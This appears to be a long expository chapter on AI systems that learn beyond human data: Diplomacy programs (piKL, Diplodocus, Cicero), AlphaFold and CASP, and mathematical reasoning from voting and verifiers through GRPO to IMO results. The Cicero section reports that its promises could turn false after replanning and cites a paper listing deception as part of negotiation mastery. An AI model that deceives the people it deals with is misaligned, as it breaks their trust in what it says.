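Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, and that A is worth 0.2 and B 0.3. With λ = 0.1, A gets a weight of 0.9 × e² ≈ 6.65 and B gets 0.1 × e³ ≈ 2.01, so the program plays B about 23% of the time. This gives U ≈ 0.216. Copying people exactly would give 0.21, and always playing B would give only 0.07, because the penalty would cancel most of the reward. With λ = 0.01, the difference in value counts ten times as much, and the program plays B more than 99.9% of the time.

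| Penalty weight λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

The formula also shows how far such a program can move from human play. An action that people take only 1% of the time can become the program's usual choice if it is slightly better and λ is small. But the program will never choose an action that has zero probability under the human policy, however good it is. In practice, the Diplomacy program considered at most 30 likely sets of orders per player, so its choices were roughly limited to what people might do.

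The value of an action depends on what the other players do, so piKL calculates policies in rounds. In each round, it draws an action for every player from that player's current policy, updates the average value of each player's possible actions against the actions drawn for the others, and recalculates the policies. After the last round, it uses the average policy over all the rounds.

Jacob and colleagues tested one piKL program against six copies of the human-trained network. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the network did and scored 21.1%. It scored 44.2% with λ = 0.01 and 52.7% with λ = 0.001. A similar search with no penalty scored 46.5%, so a slight pull towards human play made the program stronger as well as more human-like. However, the opponents were imitations of people, which favours a program that predicts human behaviour. In a more varied pool of eight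 programs, piKL scored only slightly higher than search without the penalty, 32.9% to 31.3%.

### Diplodocus among human players

piKL stayed close to human play while choosing its orders, but its networks had still learned from human games alone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues' 2022 program, Diplodocus, used a version of piKL throughout self-play training. The imitation policy stayed fixed, and kept the self-play games from drifting towards conventions that people do not use.

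The new version, DiL-piKL, also drew a different λ for each player in every round of planning, to account for both opponents who mostly follow human habits and opponents who calculate more carefully. Diplodocus then chose its own orders with a small λ, so it planned around fairly human play from the others while playing for the best result itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of their program in a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The "High" version was trained with a stronger pull towards human play than the "Low" version. BRBot, which also entered, was trained to do as well as possible against opponents that play exactly like the imitation network. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games.

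| Rank | Player | Elo rating | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% | 50 |
| 2 | Best-ranked human | 162 | 25% | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% | 50 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% | 50 |

DORA had beaten top players in the two-player game, but here it was slightly worse than average. Diplodocus's result is impressive, but its average scores had standard errors of 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not conclusively show that it is better than the best people. About the first 80 games also ended earlier than planned because of a contractor's mistake. Three experts later judged the programs' play without knowing which was which. Each picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest and named one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

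### Cicero and negotiation

Messages make the conventions far more complicated. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, introduced Cicero, which Meta entered in an online league for the full game in 2022. Cicero played 40 anonymous games and sent 5,277 messages. It more than doubled the average human score and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

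Cicero had a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which learned from internet text and then from webDiplomacy games that contained nearly 13 million messages. Its developers expected a model trained only to imitate those messages to do no better than the people who wrote them. They therefore had a separate planning system decide what the messages should try to achieve:

1. The planner predicted what each player was likely to do, given the board and the conversations so far. Its networks came from self-play with a penalty for departing from human behaviour.
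2. It chose Cicero's own orders, along with orders for the other player that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly accept.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit this plan, which the developers call an intent.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or would have been bad strategy.

To teach the model to follow a plan, the developers used another network to label each human message with the orders that its sender and recipient seemed likely to give if the conversation ended there. They trained that network on games in which players did not appear to be lying about their orders.

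Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with the planned next moves, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as high quality, compared with 21% for the plain model. The planner had clearly improved on imitation, but most of Cicero's messages were still not rated high quality.

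Cicero's messages were honest in a limited sense. The language model wrote them to match the orders Cicero planned to give at the time, which its developers say maximised honesty and made coordination easier. But Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise that matched its plan when sent could be false by the end of the turn. Honest messages could also reveal a planned attack and help the target defend against it, a problem the filters were partly meant to address.

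*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most games but concludes that it has not mastered communication and persuasion. According to the paper, mastery would require keeping words and actions consistent, discussing alliances and long-term strategy as well as immediate tactics, and using messages to persuade, deceive and negotiate. People were still better at these things. Some of the gap may have come from Cicero's design, because a program that ties its messages to its real plans gives up much of its ability to deceive. Cicero could win without negotiating as well as people do, so its league results are better evidence of its overall play than of its skill with words.

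## Protein structure: learning from measurements

Diplomacy programs used human games partly as evidence about how people behave. Programs that predict protein shapes also learn from data people collected, but these data record laboratory measurements rather than experts' thoughts or actions. The best of these programs overtook every team of experts.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The sequence largely determines the shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read sequences cheaply from DNA, but measuring a single structure can take months or years. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, count about 180,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, the field's public archive. That is less than 0.1% of the known protein sequences, so biologists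 want to compute the shape from the sequence alone.

### A blind contest

Several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein structures in the early 1990s, but some may have "predicted" structures they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). In 1994, John Moult and other scientists therefore started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which takes place every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

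The main score is GDT-TS. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and count how many amino acids are close to their measured positions, judging each by its central carbon atom:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 82.5. Lupas and colleagues describe a score of about 20 as largely random and one of about 50 as having the right overall shape. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

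For many years the most reliable way to predict a protein's structure was to find a related protein of known structure, called a template, copy its shape and adjust it. This works well when more than half of the two sequences match, but accuracy drops sharply when less than 30% matches. In the early CASP contests, the adjustments rarely brought a model closer to the target than the template was. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that by CASP7 in 2006, most of the best models improved on the best single template, though often only slightly. Lupas and colleagues write that overall progress largely stalled between CASP5 in 2002 and CASP12 in 2016.

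### Experts and automatic servers

CASP also compares teams that can use human judgement with servers, which predict structures automatically. In CASP7, servers had 48 hours for each protein, while human teams usually had three weeks and could see the servers' predictions. The servers had nearly caught up anyway, and most human teams started from a server's prediction. In CASP14, in 2020, 12 of the 20 best entries for one protein came from the same public server, in some cases with minor changes.

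CASP's human teams are experts using the best available software, so CASP doesn't measure how well people predict structures unaided. The software also makes these teams harder to beat. Programs can also be entered in the human category. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, its program for CASP14, as a human group rather than a server, according to *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*.

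### Why this is not imitation

AlphaFold's developers trained it on measured structures from the Protein Data Bank. Training it to imitate experts would have required shapes that experts had proposed, such as the human teams' old CASP entries. Most of the measured structures come from X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Others come from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, or from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which usually measures proteins in solution.

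Suppose every expert expects part of a protein to form a spiral, but measurements of its crystal show a flat strand. The network trains on the measured structure, so it learns to predict the strand rather than the spiral the experts expected.

### Evidence from evolution

The standstill ended when researchers learned to extract more information from related sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that changes one may make the protein fold badly unless the other changes too. The two positions therefore tend to change together across hundreds of related proteins from different species, which is a clue that they are close in space.

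Biologists had tried to use such clues since the first CASP, but at first they examined one pair of positions at a time and could not tell direct contacts from indirect links. From about 2010, researchers separated the two much better by fitting all pairs at once. In 2017 a group led by Jinbo Xu treated the table of possible contacts as an image and trained a deep neural network to fill it in.

The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in CASP13 in 2018, predicted distances instead of just contacts. For each pair of amino acids, its network gave a probability to each of many possible distances. The program then looked for a shape that fitted these predictions. In simplified form, it minimised

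V = −Σ log pᵢⱼ(dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between amino acids i and j in the shape under consideration, and pᵢⱼ is the probability the network gave to that distance. If the network thinks 8 Å is ten times as likely as 12 Å for some pair, moving the pair from 8 to 12 Å adds about 2.3 to V. The full version also used predicted angles along the chain.

AlphaFold's median GDT-TS was 68.5 overall and 58.9 on the hardest proteins, those without a detectable template. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reports that the best median on such proteins in the previous contest was about 40. CASP also ranks teams by adding up z-scores, which measure how far each prediction is above the average entry. On the harder proteins, AlphaFold's total was 68.3 and the runner-up's was 48.2 (*Before and after AlphaFold2*). AlphaFold won clearly, but it had the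 best model for only about a third of the targets.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 1's network learned to predict distances, and a separate procedure turned them into a shape. In AlphaFold 2, a single network produces the shape itself, so training can adjust every part of it to reduce the error in the final structure. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how it works:

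1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up with the target. It can also use templates.
2. The network passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table of all pairs of amino acids. It compares pairs in triangles, because the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.
3. Another part of the network places each amino acid in space and refines the arrangement.
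4. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process several times.

The network also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid, on a scale from 0 to 100 called pLDDT.

In CASP14, AlphaFold 2 reached a median GDT-TS of 92.4 overall and 87 on proteins without templates. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest targets, where the next best models scored below 60. Its median backbone error, excluding the worst 5% of each protein, was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the runner-up. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0 and the runner-up's to 92.1. Pearce and Zhang estimate that AlphaFold 2 produced structures of experimental quality for about 35% of the proteins without templates and 77% of those with templates. The best group in the previous three contests averaged 0% and 20%.

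Cheating was not possible in one case because the structure was still unknown. Lupas and colleagues had X-ray data for a membrane protein but had failed for almost a decade to solve its structure. They entered it as a late target, then readily solved it using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point.

They suggest that training the whole network together succeeded partly because it removed "human bias". But Jumper and colleagues still designed the network around human knowledge of geometry and evolution, such as the triangle rule, and credit this with helping it learn from limited data. Most of what they removed was hand-made intermediate steps.

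### Training on its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues also trained AlphaFold 2 on its own output, which is the closest it came to self-play. They first trained a network on measured structures, then used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences, most of which had no measured structure. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing three quarters of its training examples from these predictions and one quarter from measured structures.

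The network could learn from its own answers because it had to reach them again from less evidence. The first network made its predictions from all the related sequences, while the new one was given only a sample of them, and often only part of the protein. AlphaGo Zero's network similarly learned to choose, without a search, moves that had previously taken a search to find.

Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to see how much each contributed. They report that training the network on its own predictions "considerably improves" accuracy, though they show the size of the gain only in a graph. They also write that the network reaches high accuracy when trained on measured structures alone, so self-training improved a system that already worked well.

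Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaFold had no game results to show which of its predictions were wrong. The only check on them was its own confidence, so a confident mistake would have entered the new training set as a correct answer. The measured structures also used in training would correct only some of these mistakes. DeepMind trained the final network on such predictions in just one round, so the result does not show that repeating the process would keep raising accuracy.

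### A plateau near the top of the scale

Scores for predicting the structure of single proteins have barely improved since 2020. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) compared the best predictions for each protein in the last three CASP contests. They found a small improvement from CASP14 to CASP15 and almost none in CASP16 (2024), although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 in the meantime. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, every target had at least one prediction with the right overall fold.

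AlphaFold 3 was only slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein structures. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction* reports that on 12 single proteins from the CASP16 contest, AlphaFold 2 averaged 82.5 and two AlphaFold 3 set-ups averaged 83.0 and 83.8. For complexes, in which several proteins bind together, Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 had a small advantage, which disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates. AlphaFold 3 had a clearer advantage in predicting how small molecules such as drugs attach to proteins, where it comfortably beat every team in the contest.

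Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the plateau to errors in the measured structures, which limit how closely a prediction can match them. As evidence, they point out that teams now raise their averages by making fewer bad predictions rather than by improving their best ones.

Other evidence suggests that AlphaFold 2 had not quite reached that limit. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's predictions directly with experimental data. X-ray crystallography first produces a map of where the electrons are, and researchers then fit a model of the atoms to the map, which takes some judgement. The team used 102 maps made without using the archive's models. The archive's models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. The team had used AlphaFold to make the maps,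 so any bias should have favoured its predictions.

Some disagreement is natural, because a protein's shape varies a little with its surroundings. To allow for this, Terwilliger and colleagues also compared pairs of measured structures of the same protein in differently packed crystals.

| Difference | Prediction and measured structure | Two crystal forms of one protein |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference in the backbone | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
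| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly conflict with the map | 7% | 2% |

Even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high (a pLDDT above 90), about 10% of amino acids were more than 2 Å from their measured positions. The figure was 5% between different crystal forms of the same protein. Errors of this size matter to someone designing a drug to fit a small pocket in the protein.

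These findings conflict less with a plateau than they first appear to. GDT-TS doesn't measure side chains, and its strictest cutoff is 1 Å, so a model with every central carbon 0.9 Å out of place would get the maximum score of 100. CASP's figures also use the best prediction from any team, while Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 alone and without templates. CASP's main score may have little room left to rise even though predictions still have errors that a finer measure can detect.

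### When a prediction is better than a measurement

Measurement error limits how precisely anyone can score a prediction, but it does not strictly limit the prediction's accuracy. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that, for two of the three CASP14 targets with NMR data available, AlphaFold 2's predictions fitted the raw data at least as well as the structures that the experimenters had worked out from those data. In CASP16, predictions helped an assessor suggest possible corrections to three measured structures.

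Random errors can cancel out, as with the chess networks that outplayed the people they copied. One laboratory's errors are unlikely to match another's, so a network trained on thousands of structures can be more accurate than some of the structures it learned from.

Errors shared by the examples do not cancel out in this way. Most structures in the archive come from crystals, and Bouatta and colleagues argue that AlphaFold 2 is best understood as predicting the shape a protein takes under common crystallisation conditions. The same protein may behave differently in a living cell. For the third NMR target, a protein that moves a great deal, the experimenters' structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold's.

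No single structure would be correct for a protein with no fixed shape. By one estimate that Pearce and Zhang cite, roughly 30% of human proteins are like this, although some of them take a definite shape when they bind to a partner. AlphaFold's confidence is often low in regions without a fixed shape, which is useful information. In CASP16, predictions of proteins and other large molecules that switch between several shapes were generally poor unless a similar structure was available.

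### Where evidence is scarce

AlphaFold also needs enough related sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy drops substantially with fewer than about 30 and improves little beyond about 100. They then reran AlphaFold on the CASP14 proteins without certain databases, including sequences from sources such as soil and seawater. Leaving out either of two large databases lowered accuracy by less than one GDT point on average, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Nobody had measured structures for most of these sequences, so the system depends heavily on biological data besides the measured structures it was trained on.

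Protein complexes are harder to predict when evolutionary evidence is missing, as it is for antibodies. An antibody and the molecule it binds have not evolved together across many species, so their sequences contain few clues about how they fit together. Predictions for complexes improved enormously in CASP15, but in CASP16 they were still poor for three of the eight targets involving antibodies or nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The most successful team combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method.

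The structure of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, is even harder to predict. In CASP16, deep learning did no better on RNA than traditional methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known. The best server slightly outperformed every human team on single proteins, but on RNA, automatic methods still did worse than modelling guided by people (*Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*).

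Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that the archive has far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. That is plausible, but RNA also folds through different interactions, which may make it harder to predict with any amount of data. A lack of examples also doesn't explain every weak result. Among single proteins in CASP16, lower accuracy was most closely linked to large size. Of the 21 targets on which nobody reached a GDT-TS of 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

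The organisers chose the targets for CASP17, in 2026, with these weaknesses in mind. In *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (CASP, 2026), they write that the previous results "suggest a performance plateau" and list antibodies, RNA, moving molecules and proteins with few known relatives among the priorities. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's program, EnsembleFold, gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best candidate. However, a team can come first without raising accuracy beyond that of CASP16.

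*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on predicting protein structures from amino-acid sequences in a limited time. The agents did reasonably well when they could look up known sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they could not. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

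## Competition mathematics: from written solutions to checked answers

When AlphaFold's developers trained it on its own predictions, they had only the network's confidence to judge which predictions to trust. Mathematics allows a firmer check, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or test every step of a formal proof. Language models first learned mathematics by imitating human writing, and developers then added such checks in stages, so we can see roughly what each stage contributed.

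### How far written mathematics went

Two sets of problems became the standard tests. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Both sets come with human-written solutions for training, but only the final answer counts towards the score.

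Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 MATH problems to each of six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and three others solved 13, 14 and 15. A former contestant in the US national olympiad and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each solved 18. The medallist made only small arithmetic errors. With so few people and problems, these scores give only a rough human range of about 40% to 90%.

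The first language models tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger raised its score only from 5.4% to 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that at this rate a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would probably require new algorithms.

Google's Minerva passed 40% the next year with 540 billion parameters, or about 5 × 10^11. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*) made it by further training PaLM, a general language model, to predict text, without rewards, on 38.5 billion tokens from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. The table shows the scores on MATH, including the result of voting among many sampled answers.

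| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Training on more human mathematics almost quadrupled the largest model's score, but with one answer per problem, the model still scored below the student who disliked mathematics. The gain from 62 to 540 billion parameters looks small, but this may reflect limited training rather than a plateau. The largest model had trained on only 26 billion tokens in this stage, compared with 109 billion for the middle one, and Lewkowycz and colleagues call it "highly undertrained".

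Scores kept rising with later models. *Llemma* (2023) introduced an open model with 7 billion parameters that scored 18.0%, ahead of the smallest Minerva. In 2024, *DeepSeekMath*, by Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported 36.2% for a base model of the same size, which beat the largest Minerva with about one-eightieth of its parameters. At the end of that year, DeepSeek-V3's base model reached 61.6%. These later scores are a less clean test of imitating people because the web by then contained many solutions written by AI models, as DeepSeek has acknowledged. But the scores show no sign of a plateau at human level. When developers turned to training on rewards, models that only predicted text were still improving and were well below the best students.

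Cobbe and colleagues made a similar forecast for GSM8K. They estimated that a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human solutions would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%. OpenAI reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA now lists several models at 99% or higher.

### Voting among many answers

The simplest improvement needs no further training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had PaLM write 40 solutions to each problem, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

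Low-temperature sampling helped the ChessFormers for much the same reason, since mistakes vary more than correct answers do. But voting on final answers can also find a right answer that choosing the most likely next word would miss. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by three routes, each with a probability of 15%, and a wrong answer by a single route with a probability of 30%. Following the most likely route gives the wrong answer, while a vote over many samples favours the right one by 45% to 30%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can therefore succeed even when a model is usually wrong. It still fails when the most common answer is wrong.

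Voting also helps most when the model already has some skill. The same procedure raised the score of a much weaker 20-billion-parameter model only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting works only when answers are easy to compare, which rules out proofs, since two correct proofs may share almost no sentences.

### Training a checker

Wang and colleagues noticed that PaLM gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities, so weighting the votes by probability did not help. Cobbe and colleagues had already tried training a separate network to tell good solutions from bad ones:

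1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human solutions to the 7,500 training problems, stopping early so that its solutions stayed varied.
2. It wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. A second network, the checker, learned to predict these marks.
4. On each new problem, the first network wrote 100 solutions and the checker picked one.

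The 175-billion-parameter model solved about 35% of the test problems with fine-tuning alone and 55% with the checker added. A 6-billion-parameter model with a checker slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one. The first network learned from solutions written by people, but the checker learned from that network's attempts, including its failures.

The checker was far from perfect. Some solutions with faulty reasoning were marked correct because they reached the right answer. When Cobbe and colleagues varied how many solutions the smaller model generated per problem, its accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the checker rates as correct.

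### Learning from its own correct solutions

Voting and checking improve the choice among a model's answers but leave the model itself unchanged. Zelikman and colleagues' *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, turned the chosen answers into training data. *EpiCaR* (2026) outlines the loop:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. A program keeps only the solutions whose final answer is correct.
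3. For questions the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
4. The model trains on the successful solutions from both steps, and the process repeats.

The model is trained with the usual imitation loss, but on solutions it wrote itself. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) notes that this requires only answers to the questions, not human-written reasoning. AlphaGo Zero also learned to imitate improved versions of its own choices, though it improved them by search rather than by filtering.

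In Zelikman and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 10.7% this way, compared with 5.8% when trained to answer directly. The method needs a model that sometimes succeeds. GPT-2 produced too few correct solutions to learn from, even in simple arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions cause the opposite problem, because bad reasoning leads to the right answer half the time.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

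STaR discards wrong solutions, although they too contain information. Reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward uses them, by making the steps in correct solutions more probable and those in wrong solutions less probable. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used way of doing this, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer i gets an advantage, which measures how much better its reward was than the group's average:

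Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The first training step then changes the model's weights by roughly the rule that AlphaGo's self-play used, with the advantage in place of the game's result. The two correct answers pull three times as hard, one for one, as the six wrong ones push. The size of the adjustment depends on how rare success was:

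| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | None | 0 if all are wrong |

If all eight answers are right, their advantages are also zero, so the model learns nothing from questions that are too easy or too hard for it. Developers therefore choose questions of medium difficulty. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, for example, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra on 9,597 problems that it had solved in one to three of four attempts.

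GRPO also has two limits on how much training changes the model. It stops rewarding a change in a word's probability once that probability has moved by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, since the model last generated answers. It also usually penalises the model for moving far from the version it started from, much as AlphaStar's and Diplodocus's training kept them close to human play.

GRPO saves a good deal of computation by comparing answers within a group. Earlier methods usually trained a second large network to estimate how well the model would do on each question, while GRPO uses the group's average score instead.

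### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3's base model, skipping the usual step of first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Training rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a set format. DeepSeek tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%.

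This stage used no human solutions, but R1-Zero did not start from zero as AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas R1-Zero's base model had been trained on a vast amount of human mathematics and could already solve about one AIME problem in six. Without that start, nearly every group of answers would have been entirely wrong and provided nothing to learn from. Researchers disagree about whether the reward training adds new ability or mainly makes existing ability more reliable.

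During training, R1-Zero also learned to write much longer solutions, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, so part of its improvement came from doing more computation for each answer. Other developers' reasoning models made similar progress. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that language models could at first solve only the easiest problems in contests such as the AIME, but improved rapidly across these contests within about a year.

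### Proofs that a computer can check

A final answer can be right by luck, and Olympiad problems usually ask for a proof. One option is to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step.

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University described in *Nature* in January 2024, learned to prove geometry theorems without human proofs. It combines a language model with a deduction engine, which applies rules of geometry until it finds nothing new. The engine often gets stuck because a proof needs an extra point or line that the problem does not mention, so the language model suggests one. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to add the midpoint of the third side, because the line from there to the opposite corner splits the triangle into two matching halves.

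Trinh and colleagues generated the model's training examples by machine. They drew random diagrams, had the deduction engine derive everything it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it depended on. If a proof used a point that the theorem's statement did not need, the model learned to suggest that point. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which needed extra points.

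AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. Its deduction engine alone solved 14, or 18 with hand-written rules for adding points. The system depended on human knowledge, since people supplied the rules of geometry and the kinds of diagram to draw, but it learned without human proofs, so their quality could not limit it. A later system, TongGeometry, also proposes problems. Three of its problems appeared in a Chinese team qualifying exam and a US olympiad in 2024, according to Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026).

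AlphaProof works in Lean and covers other areas of mathematics. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), AlphaProof's network first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. Lean proofs are scarce, so another model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement, using a tree search like AlphaZero's, and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the altered statement, and Lean could still check the result.

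AlphaProof trained again after receiving each of the hardest problems. It generated many variations of the problem, such as simpler cases, and learned from trying to prove them.

### Three years of Olympiad results

Contestants at the IMO, all under 20, attempt six problems worth seven points each in two sessions of four and a half hours. AI systems have gone from a silver-medal score to full marks in three years.

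| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Contestants who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 58 of 609 |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, and an experimental OpenAI model | 35 each | 26 of 630 |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0, and Huawei's Celia | 42 each | None of 666 |

The conditions also changed. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that in 2024 experts translated the problems into formal languages by hand and the systems took two to three days. The systems missed gold by one point. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants had fully solved, but neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

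In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI read the IMO problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. IMO officials certified Google's score, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Scientific American reports that five students got full marks.

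OpenAI and Google described their training differently. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote, in a thread quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that its model was not specific to the IMO and used new general techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Google gave Gemini additional reinforcement learning on mathematical problems and proofs, according to another post by Willison, but also a curated collection of high-quality solutions, so human solutions were still useful to a gold-medal system.

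*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports the first perfect AI score at the 2026 contest. According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished, worked under a time limit and submitted their solutions to the organisers for grading. Seven students also earned the perfect score of 42. The agent system in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) solved formal versions of all six problems, written in Lean, and all 672 problems in a benchmark drawn from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

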